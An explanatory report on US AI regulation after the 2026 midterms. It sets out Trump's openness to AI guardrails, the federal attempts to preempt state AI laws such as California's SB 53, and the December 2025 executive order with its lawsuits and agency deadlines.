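# Trump's November 2026 openness to AI guardrails and his earlier push to preempt state AI laws

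## The interview of 8 November 2026 and the election before it

On 8 November 2026 President Donald Trump told the CBS programme "60 Minutes" that he did not mind "guardrails" on artificial intelligence (AI). He was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. Five days earlier his Republican Party had lost both chambers of Congress. Since returning to office in 2025 Trump had opposed broad restrictions on AI. He had also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules, by backing action in Congress and by signing an executive order in December 2025.

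In this debate, a guardrail is any limit or safeguard on how people build or use AI, whoever sets it and whether or not anyone can enforce it. Examples include a safety test that the law requires before a company releases a product and a promise that a company makes and can later drop. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law gives way if it conflicts with a law that Congress has validly passed. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress and binds the agencies within the limits of existing law, but it cannot repeal a state's statute, and a later president can revoke it.

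Whether AI should have guardrails is therefore a separate question from preemption, which determines whether states can write them. Someone could want strict limits and also want only the federal government to set them. Trump's statement that he does not mind guardrails does not by itself show what he thinks of a law passed in California or New York.

### The midterm result

Americans voted on Tuesday, 3 November. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026), published on the evening of the broadcast, reported that Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and at least seven in the Senate. The broadcast opened with the defeat, and its introduction added that Democrats had taken statewide offices in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that they had not won in decades (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026).

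Republicans came out of the 2024 election with 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats. The losses CBS reported would leave them with fewer than 180 House seats and no more than 46 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Until then, the outgoing Congress, with its Republican majorities, can still pass laws.

A majority of that size lets Democrats decide which bills come to a vote, but not make law alone. Under the filibuster, a minority in the Senate can hold up most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. With about 54 seats, Democrats would need around six Republicans to get an AI bill through. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. At full attendance that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats are well short of both numbers. Trump's attitude to AI rules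 therefore still matters after the defeat, because Democrats can now send him a bill with some Republican votes, and he can block it.

### How far AI mattered to voters

It is harder to say how much AI affected the result. Writing three days after the vote, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) called election day a turning point for AI policy and proof that voters dislike unchecked AI. Their article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, appeared in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. They conceded that people did not vote on AI alone, but said it probably touched on matters that did decide votes, including the economy, worry about corruption, and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

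That account of how a technology becomes an election issue seems plausible but is hard to test. A voter angry about prices or about rich men's influence on the White House may or may not have AI companies in mind, and the seat totals look the same either way. The argument supports the claim that AI had become part of a wider complaint, but not that Republicans lost any particular seat because of AI.

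Technology shares fell sharply after the vote. Irwin and colleagues attributed the fall to fears that the Democratic victory would slow the building of data centers, which house the computers that run AI. The fall is evidence of what investors expected the new Congress to do, but it provides little evidence of why people voted as they did.

There were signs before the election that Republicans saw AI as a weakness. According to Greg Sargent, the New Republic's podcast host, the party was trying to look concerned about where the technology was heading, and Trump kept getting in the way. The 15 September episode (Sargent, 2026, in *Transcript*) covered a series of angry statements Trump made about AI and the damage they did to the party's midterm plan. The New Republic is a liberal magazine critical of Trump, so its word "tirades" may be exaggerated. Still, the party's effort to look concerned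 suggests it thought voters cared about AI.

In *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, cites a survey in which 77 percent of respondents supported a Trump deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9 percent opposed it. The institute presents this as support for the guardrails Trump was calling for. But the question was about terrorists, and few people would oppose keeping such weapons from them. Respondents who supported the deal could want many new rules for American companies, or none. The survey shows little opposition to one kind of safeguard, a deal between governments against a common enemy, but it doesn't show how the public would divide over a law that binds AI developers at home.

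When Ross Douthat asked Trump for his analysis of the defeat, Trump first said that he had not been on the ballot, then talked about the size of his rallies (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Elsewhere in the interview, he admitted to some "bad messaging" on the economy. He may have softened on AI because it had hurt his party, but that is an inference from the timing.

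### The exchange on AI

The interviewer was Ross Douthat, a longtime conservative columnist at The New York Times who had recently become a correspondent for "60 Minutes". CBS taped the conversation three days after the election, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and aired it that Sunday. The network's description of the broadcast lists AI among the subjects, along with the midterms, the Iran war, immigration and Trump's possible successors.

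Douthat brought up China, asking Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of it, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Trump did not choose between accepting the risks and losing the race. He did not dismiss the risks as imaginary, but said they were manageable. If they are, the choice mostly goes away, because a country that can control a risk does not have to accept it to win. Reuters does not report him explaining how the risks would be managed or who would manage them.

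Trump then said the sentence that made the headline, "I don't mind guardrails." Someone who doesn't mind guardrails may still do nothing to bring them about, so the remark would be almost worthless from a senator. It matters more from a president because he can veto bills. If Congress sends him a bill and he truly doesn't mind it, it becomes law. The remark's value depends on whether he would feel the same about the text of an actual bill.

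His condition, according to Reuters, was that regulations must not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China, where by his account AI faces no comparable limits. Taken literally, this would rule out a law that left American companies far behind but allow one that only slowed them down. But it was a spoken phrase in a long interview, and Trump didn't say how far behind is too far or who would judge, so supporters and opponents of almost any AI bill could disagree about whether it met the condition.

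Trump accepts "guardrails," a word Reuters quotes directly, but fears "regulations," a word from Reuters' paraphrase. If he drew that distinction himself, he may have meant that he welcomes informal safeguards but is wary of binding law, which would fit his earlier preference, as Reuters describes it, for letting technology companies police themselves. If the distinction comes only from the reporter's choice of words, it isn't evidence of what he meant.

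In September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and that became Trump's preferred name for it in the autumn. So before the interview, Trump had already accepted that the United States could build one kind of safeguard with China, even though he did not want to fall behind it.

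Reuters reports that Trump was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but doesn't quote him directly on this. As far as the report shows, he had no particular Democrats in mind, and the outcome would depend on which ones he worked with. Irwin and colleagues argue that the party won its large majority with little agreement on AI, because many different kinds of Democrats won, and they expect it to split under pressure to deliver something voters can feel. Trump's offer could lead to a narrow bill with the moderates or to nothing.

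Trump also said that his administration had once threatened a leading AI executive with jail, and he offered this as a reason to trust him with the AI companies (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive*).

### What he left out, and what the broadcast cut

In Reuters' account, Trump names no rule he would accept or bill he would sign, and state laws do not come up. Reuters concluded that his comments suggested some openness to safeguards, "though it remains unclear at what level". "Level" could mean how strict the safeguards would be or which government would set them, and the reported remarks do not settle either question. The absence of state laws from the account is weak evidence by itself, because the story is only a few paragraphs long and the interview was longer. But Trump does not withdraw his campaign against state AI laws in any of the reported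 remarks.

CBS put a 51-minute version of the interview online, and more than 28 minutes of it never aired, according to Molloy (2026), who compared the two versions in *‘60 Minutes’ Edited Trump the Way He Sued Them for Editing Harris*. Some of the cuts came from the middle of an answer. In a reply about Ukraine, for instance, the editors removed a claim that an election "was rigged" and joined the sentences on either side, so viewers heard them as continuous speech. None of the cuts Molloy describes concerns AI. The extended transcript is still the safer source for Trump's exact words, and Reuters does not specify which version it used.

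Trump sued CBS over the editing of its 2024 interview with Kamala Harris, and the network's parent company paid $16 million to settle. This time Molloy found no complaint from the White House in the three days after the broadcast, which is some evidence that Trump was content with how he came across.

Another answer from the same interview may be a better guide to how seriously to take the AI remark. Trump told Douthat that his deportation policy "might be too tough", a larger concession than anything he said about AI, and on an issue that had been central to his politics since 2015. According to Newsroom America, several officials then told CBS that the administration was unlikely to scale back the crackdown.

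## What preemption of state AI laws means, and the attempts to pass it in Congress

Between 2025 and the 2026 election, Congress considered several proposals to override state AI laws. They differed in how much state law they would have removed and whether they would have replaced it with federal rules. A proposal to remove California's safety rules without replacing them is hard to reconcile with support for guardrails.

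### The forms of preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute says which state laws it displaces. Its reach depends on the wording. *Preemption and Privacy Law*, a Congressional Research Service report (Linebaugh, 2025), discusses two common terms, "related to" and "covering". Courts have read "related to" broadly, so it can displace state laws that touch the subject only indirectly. They have read "covering" more narrowly, so it usually displaces a state law only if federal rules substantially address the same matter. Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists state laws that the statute does not displace.

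Preemption is implied when no clause in a federal statute settles the matter but a court infers from the rest of the statute that it overrides the state law. The court may find that federal regulation fills the whole field, that nobody could obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. These tests can be broad. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), obeying both laws can count as impossible even if a company could avoid the conflict by not selling its product. A state law can also obstruct Congress's purpose if Congress wanted a uniform system or meant its own rules as a maximum.

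A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage, while a federal ceiling is a national standard that states may not exceed. People who ask for "one federal standard" usually want a ceiling, because a floor would still let states add fifty different sets of rules. A moratorium bans states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress can pass one without writing any federal rules.

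### One state law under each form

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

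Suppose Congress passed a law that required the same companies to publish a framework and report incidents within 30 days, but did not mention employees. If the federal law were a floor, all of SB 53 would survive. A company that reported an incident within 15 days would meet both deadlines.

If the federal rule were a ceiling, California could keep its framework rule only where it required no more than the federal one. The 15-day deadline would no longer apply, and companies would have 30 days. The protection for employees would probably survive, unless Congress wrote the ceiling to cover everything related to AI development.

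An express preemption clause could go further and bar states from regulating frameworks and incident reports at all. Even a California rule identical to the federal one would then be preempted, so California could no longer enforce it against a company that federal officials had decided to leave alone.

If Congress included no clause, a company that objected to the 15-day deadline would have to challenge it in court. Because the company could obey both laws by reporting within 15 days, it would need to show that Congress meant companies to have the full 30 days, perhaps to give them time to investigate. The outcome would depend on why the judge thought Congress chose 30 days.

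Under a moratorium with no federal rules, California could not enforce the framework or reporting duties, and no other government would impose them. Companies could keep publishing frameworks voluntarily, as several did before SB 53, or stop.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Congress first tried a moratorium, which was part of Trump's large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill in May 2025. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing, for ten years, laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It had some exceptions, but it set no federal safety duties for AI developers. In *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), the law firm Goodwin described the moratorium as part of Trump's domestic agenda and estimated that it would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures.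 SB 53, which had not yet become law, was one of those bills.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts it to matters of federal money. The Senate version would therefore have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). This was much weaker than the House clause, since California could have kept its laws by giving up its share.

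Some Republicans still objected to the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium, about shortening it from ten years to five. When the talks failed, she joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, also saw the amendment as the end of the compromise. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the moratorium.

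The count probably exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea. Since Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment, Cruz must have voted to remove the provision he had been trying to save. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from losing in public. But if many Republicans had thought the moratorium was popular, more of them would have voted to keep it.

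The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House passed it 218–214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Trump wanted the moratorium, but he accepted the bill without it rather than delay his tax cuts.

### The call for one federal standard and the defense bill

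Trump joined the push on 18 November 2025, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that the country needed one federal standard instead of fifty state regimes, and that without it China would easily catch up in AI. He told Congress to put the standard in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures to it that might fail on their own.

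A federal standard would do more than a moratorium, at least on paper. Trump wrote that it could protect children and prevent censorship, but he did not describe any safety duties for companies building frontier models, so a federal law with very few requirements would have met his request.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the defense bill. Members of both parties and several Republican governors objected, and in early December Scalise conceded that this was not the right bill for it. Congress passed the defense bill without it. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which also required White House officials to draft a proposal for Congress.

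### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The White House released that proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on 20 March 2026. The four-page document made 27 recommendations in seven areas, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drafted the framework. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that it created no legal obligations and that only Congress could turn it into law.

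The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). According to *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, from the legal newsletter lawsnap, states would have lost most of their power to regulate how companies develop AI, but kept their powers over consumer protection, fraud, child safety, zoning and their own purchasing of AI. California could still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud, but the plan would probably have preempted SB 53, because it regulates developers.

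The line between developing AI and using it would be hard to draw, as the newsletter's title suggests. For example, a state might ban discrimination by software that screens job applicants. If the ban applies to employers, it regulates the use of AI. But employers cannot fix a biased model, so in practice the ban might force the developer to retrain it.

The White House also wanted to rely on existing agencies for oversight, so no new regulator would have taken over the work of SB 53. Kraus (2026) noted in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that the plan left some major issues unaddressed and already had House Speaker Mike Johnson's support.

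### The bills of 2026

Several members of Congress went further than the White House on safety. Two days before the White House published its plan, Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She had led the vote to protect state AI laws the previous July, but this draft would have preempted state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In return, it would have let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers for harm from a defective design or a failure to warn, the National Law Review reported. The threat of a lawsuit is a guardrail, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't require developers to publish or report anything before something goes wrong. Congress had not passed the proposal by the election.

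In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, convinced her. On 4 June 2026, the two of them and two more members from each party released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was 269 pages long, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call.

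The draft would have preempted state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. In exchange, it would have set federal duties very close to California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework. Developers would also have had to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53 has the same thresholds and deadlines. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and, unlike California's law, required large developers to hire a federally licensed outside body to check their safety work.

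So California would have lost its law for three years while companies there kept most of the same duties. When the preemption expired, states could again have added their own requirements to the federal rules. The Illinois legislature had just passed its own frontier safety bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, so the number of state laws at stake was growing.

Some who wanted federal rules were dissatisfied with the draft. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The House Democrats' commission on AI also called it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, recalled that much of the criticism concerned preemption.

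Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues followed on 23 July with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors and their control over their own purchasing.

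SB 53's framework and reporting duties clearly fall within those areas, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the law as a target, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California might argue that its duties are not "new", since they were already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill. But section 9 also stops states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that the sponsors had existing ones in mind. SB 53's protection for employees would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not their staff. The FRONTIER Act is therefore narrower than the June draft, but section 9 has no expiry date.

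The bill's main federal duties would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to publish a framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit each year. The biggest developers would also have to give a licensed outside body continuing access to their records. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the rules. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

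Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, spoke of "guardrails," the word Trump would use in November. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill she was supporting combined binding federal safety rules with preemption of state ones.

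Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, thought the new bill was better than the June draft but still wanted major changes (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). In early September, the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

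Senate negotiators were working on their own version. They wanted to override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). By early October, Cantwell's own frontier AI framework was also under discussion. No preemption bill had become law by the election on 3 November.

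### The case for preemption

The most common argument for preemption is that, without it, states will produce fifty different sets of rules. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought a federal framework like Cantwell's could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaced state law. He argued that a patchwork of state rules had proved costly and confusing for earlier digital technologies (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). Some Democrats agree, including Scott Peters of California, who backed the FRONTIER Act partly because it would set uniform standards across the country.

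In 2025 all fifty states considered AI legislation and 38 enacted some, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). But calling these laws "conflicting" overstates the problem. Many of them deal with different subjects, and where they overlap, a company can often obey all of them by following the strictest. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually gives them 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours has generally met both deadlines. Following several laws is still more work than following one, and the work grows with each state that adds its own.

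A second argument for preemption is that state rules could protect big companies from competition, because a startup, unlike Google, can't afford lawyers in fifty states. ARI (2025) set out this case in a report on preemption, citing Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two of its main advocates. Frazier had defended the ten-year pause, and he and Thierer had urged Congress to respond to the thousand or so AI bills then before the states.

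This seems right about some state laws, but not about SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Colorado's 2024 AI law is a better example. It made developers and deployers (the businesses that use AI systems) assess their systems' impact and disclose foreseeable risks, according to CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. A small company could well struggle with that. But the FRONTIER Act, the preemption proposal with the best chance of Democratic votes, would have done the least for small firms, because it preempts only rules about catastrophic risk and would leave most of a law like Colorado's in place.

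Supporters also argue that state AI laws affect interstate commerce. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so a California rule can govern what people in Texas get, although Texans never voted for it. The December 2025 order also cites this effect, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It is a fair reason for Congress to legislate, but it does not make the state laws unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers work elsewhere.

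### The case against preemption

Opponents reply that states act when Congress doesn't. After the 99–1 vote, Cantwell said that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes (fake but realistic audio or video of real people) and make autonomous vehicles safe (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). She did not oppose a national law and said the vote would make one easier to write. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can answer that their bill would not preempt the laws she mentioned.

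They have a weaker answer on speed. Many state legislatures meet every year and can amend a law that has stopped working, while Congress had passed no major AI safety law. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

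The other main objection is that preemption may remove state rules when there are no federal rules to replace them. In a November report, the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned that a moratorium would remove public safeguards and could entrench the AI industry's power. It wanted a strong federal floor and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, with states free to go further. Londono would reply, correctly, that a floor leaves the patchwork in place. The two sides disagree about whether differing rules are worse than a national rule that turns out too weak.

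The FRONTIER Act mostly meets this objection, but it leaves a gap at the start. Companies would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption in section 9 has no delayed start. Unless a court decided that SB 53's duties were not "new", California could lose its framework rule immediately and wait up to a year for the federal one. Congress could fix this by making preemption begin when the federal duties do.

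The objection applies most strongly to what Trump himself supported. The 2025 moratorium included no federal safety duties for developers, his November 2025 post did not propose any, and the White House plan of March 2026 relied on existing agencies. Members of Congress made the proposals that combined preemption with new duties or liability for frontier developers. Accepting guardrails in November 2026 was therefore consistent with wanting a single national standard, but it was a change from supporting a moratorium without federal safety duties.

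The FRONTIER Act would also have required Trump to accept limits on his own power. Under section 8, federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, which required written findings and court review.

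## The December 2025 order against state AI laws and its results

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed. The order did not repeal any state laws, because an executive order cannot override them. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info, says that overriding state law takes a statute, a treaty, or a regulation that an agency issues under powers from Congress. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point about executive orders on social media a few days before the signing.

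State AI laws therefore stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

Trump told the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list their worst laws and withhold money, two regulators to look for ways to preempt state law under their existing powers, and his advisers to write a bill. He did not repeal any state laws. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), measures state laws against a policy of American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but that policy isn't law. A judge can strike down a state statute for violating the Constitution or conflicting with a federal statute, but not for conflicting with the president's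 policy. So the agencies needed another legal basis for each task.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. He suggested arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, but allowed any other legal ground. Neither suggested argument looks strong. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law makes the commerce argument harder, and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

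The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. Its first visible target was Colorado's 2024 law, the only state law Trump named in the order, Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump complained that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

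Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's law on 9 April, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent their products from disadvantaging people of one race or sex, even by accident, and the department argued that companies could do that only by taking race and sex into account. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

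This civil rights argument used neither of the grounds Trump had suggested. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted that the department did not mention effects on other states in its complaint or the task force in its press release. LexBlog nevertheless credits the task force with the move. Either way, the department was doing what the order asked for.

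Three days after the department stepped in, a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The courts had not fully ruled on whether the law was constitutional when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)), along with the bias audits and the diversity provision that the department had challenged (Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026)).

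Colorado was already moving toward this rewrite before the order. Polis, a Democrat, had spent two years asking legislators to revise the law before it took effect. He had even supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress, according to the privacy group EPIC. A news report carried by ArcaMax traces the new text to a group of technology companies, business groups, unions and progressive organisations that Polis brought together in late 2025. Its members agreed on a compromise and urged the legislature not to change it, and large majorities of both parties voted for it. The lawsuit may have sped up the process or led to the removal of the diversity provision, but it seems unlikely to have produced the whole rewrite.

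Colorado also kept regulating AI. From 1 January 2027, companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. Companies must give anyone who is turned down an explanation within 30 days, and that person can ask for a human to review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC thought the rewritten law might leave xAI with only some of its claims, or none. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), warned that the case could still delay the new law. Addicting Info described the court fight as continuing in late October.

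### The filing against Minnesota

Minnesota is a better test of whether federal pressure works on a state that doesn't want to change its law. In May 2026 its legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that turn photographs of real people into nude images. xAI, whose Grok software can generate images, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its opinion without joining the case. It argued that Minnesota's law reached further than federal law (The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*) and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry (Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*). But going further than federal law is a problem for a state only if the federal law bars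 states from doing so. The department also did not ask the judge to block the ban, so this intervention was much weaker than the one in Colorado.

In his 4 September ruling, the judge refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also doubted that xAI feared serious harm, since it had waited almost three months to sue. Neither finding settles xAI's main claim, that the ban violates the First Amendment, but the ban stayed in force while the case continued.

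In both states, the federal government backed a lawsuit that a company had already filed. It did not challenge California's SB 53 in either case, although SB 53 is the state law that affects frontier developers most.

### The list that everything else depended on

The commerce secretary had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and name the "onerous" ones. The evaluation had to list any law that requires models to change their truthful outputs and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure criterion could have covered SB 53, depending on how the department read the First Amendment.

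S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described the coming list as a road map for the litigation task force. States on the list were also to lose some of their federal broadband funding.

The deadline passed without a list of onerous state laws. In late April, Axios reported that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had both missed their deadlines, and that the Commerce Department had not responded to Axios's questions (*Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026)). One explanation was that the agencies had little time to write novel policies that would survive in court. Jenner & Block also found no list at the end of April, and Addicting Info's October account mentions only the instruction to write one. The government therefore seems to have officially identified no onerous state laws other than the Colorado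 law that Trump had singled out himself.

Even without a list, the department could have discouraged state AI laws, because a legislator who doesn't know which laws will cost the state money might avoid passing any. But the longer the department went without publishing the list, the less reason legislators had to worry about it.

### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays states to bring internet service to places without it. The program had about $21 billion left over, more than forty times the $500 million fund in the Senate's failed version of the moratorium, and Trump wanted to use it as leverage. The Commerce Department was supposed to issue a notice by 11 March making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks.

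Five days before the deadline, the agency that runs the program postponed the notice, saying it needed time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). On 3 September it issued a notice on a different subject, under which some of the $21 billion would go towards connecting homes and businesses that the program had missed. Guidance on other uses would wait until the agency knew how much those connections would cost.

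The wait could last about nine months, until June 2027. States could spend up to 97 days settling which places qualify and another 90 on bidding, and the agency would then have 90 days to review their plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One outside estimate put the cost of the extra connections at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would also leave less money to threaten states with.

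As of September, a general delay, not their AI laws, had kept states from receiving any of the leftover money for these other purposes. California was waiting along with states that had hardly regulated AI.

Even with a notice, the department might have trouble defending the condition in court, because Congress created the program to pay for broadband and did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws. Trump seems to have seen this difficulty, since he ordered the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

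Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money, and decide whether it could refuse them to states with conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could sign an agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. This could have reached much further than broadband, into any field where Washington gives grants, but Trump set no deadline.

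### The tasks for the two regulators

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53's reporting rules would have been an obvious candidate for preemption under such a standard. But the order gave the FCC 90 days from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, and because there was no list, that period never began. Even if it had, the order required the FCC only to open a proceeding on whether to write a standard, and companies would surely have asked what authority a telecommunications regulator has over AI models.

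The FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Trump gave it until 11 March to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful answers. It published a proposal at the start of July, almost four months late.

The FTC argues that users expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model's answers towards some other goal, even if it does so to obey a state law (*Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The FTC gave Colorado's law as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme. Colorado had already repealed the rules in question (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

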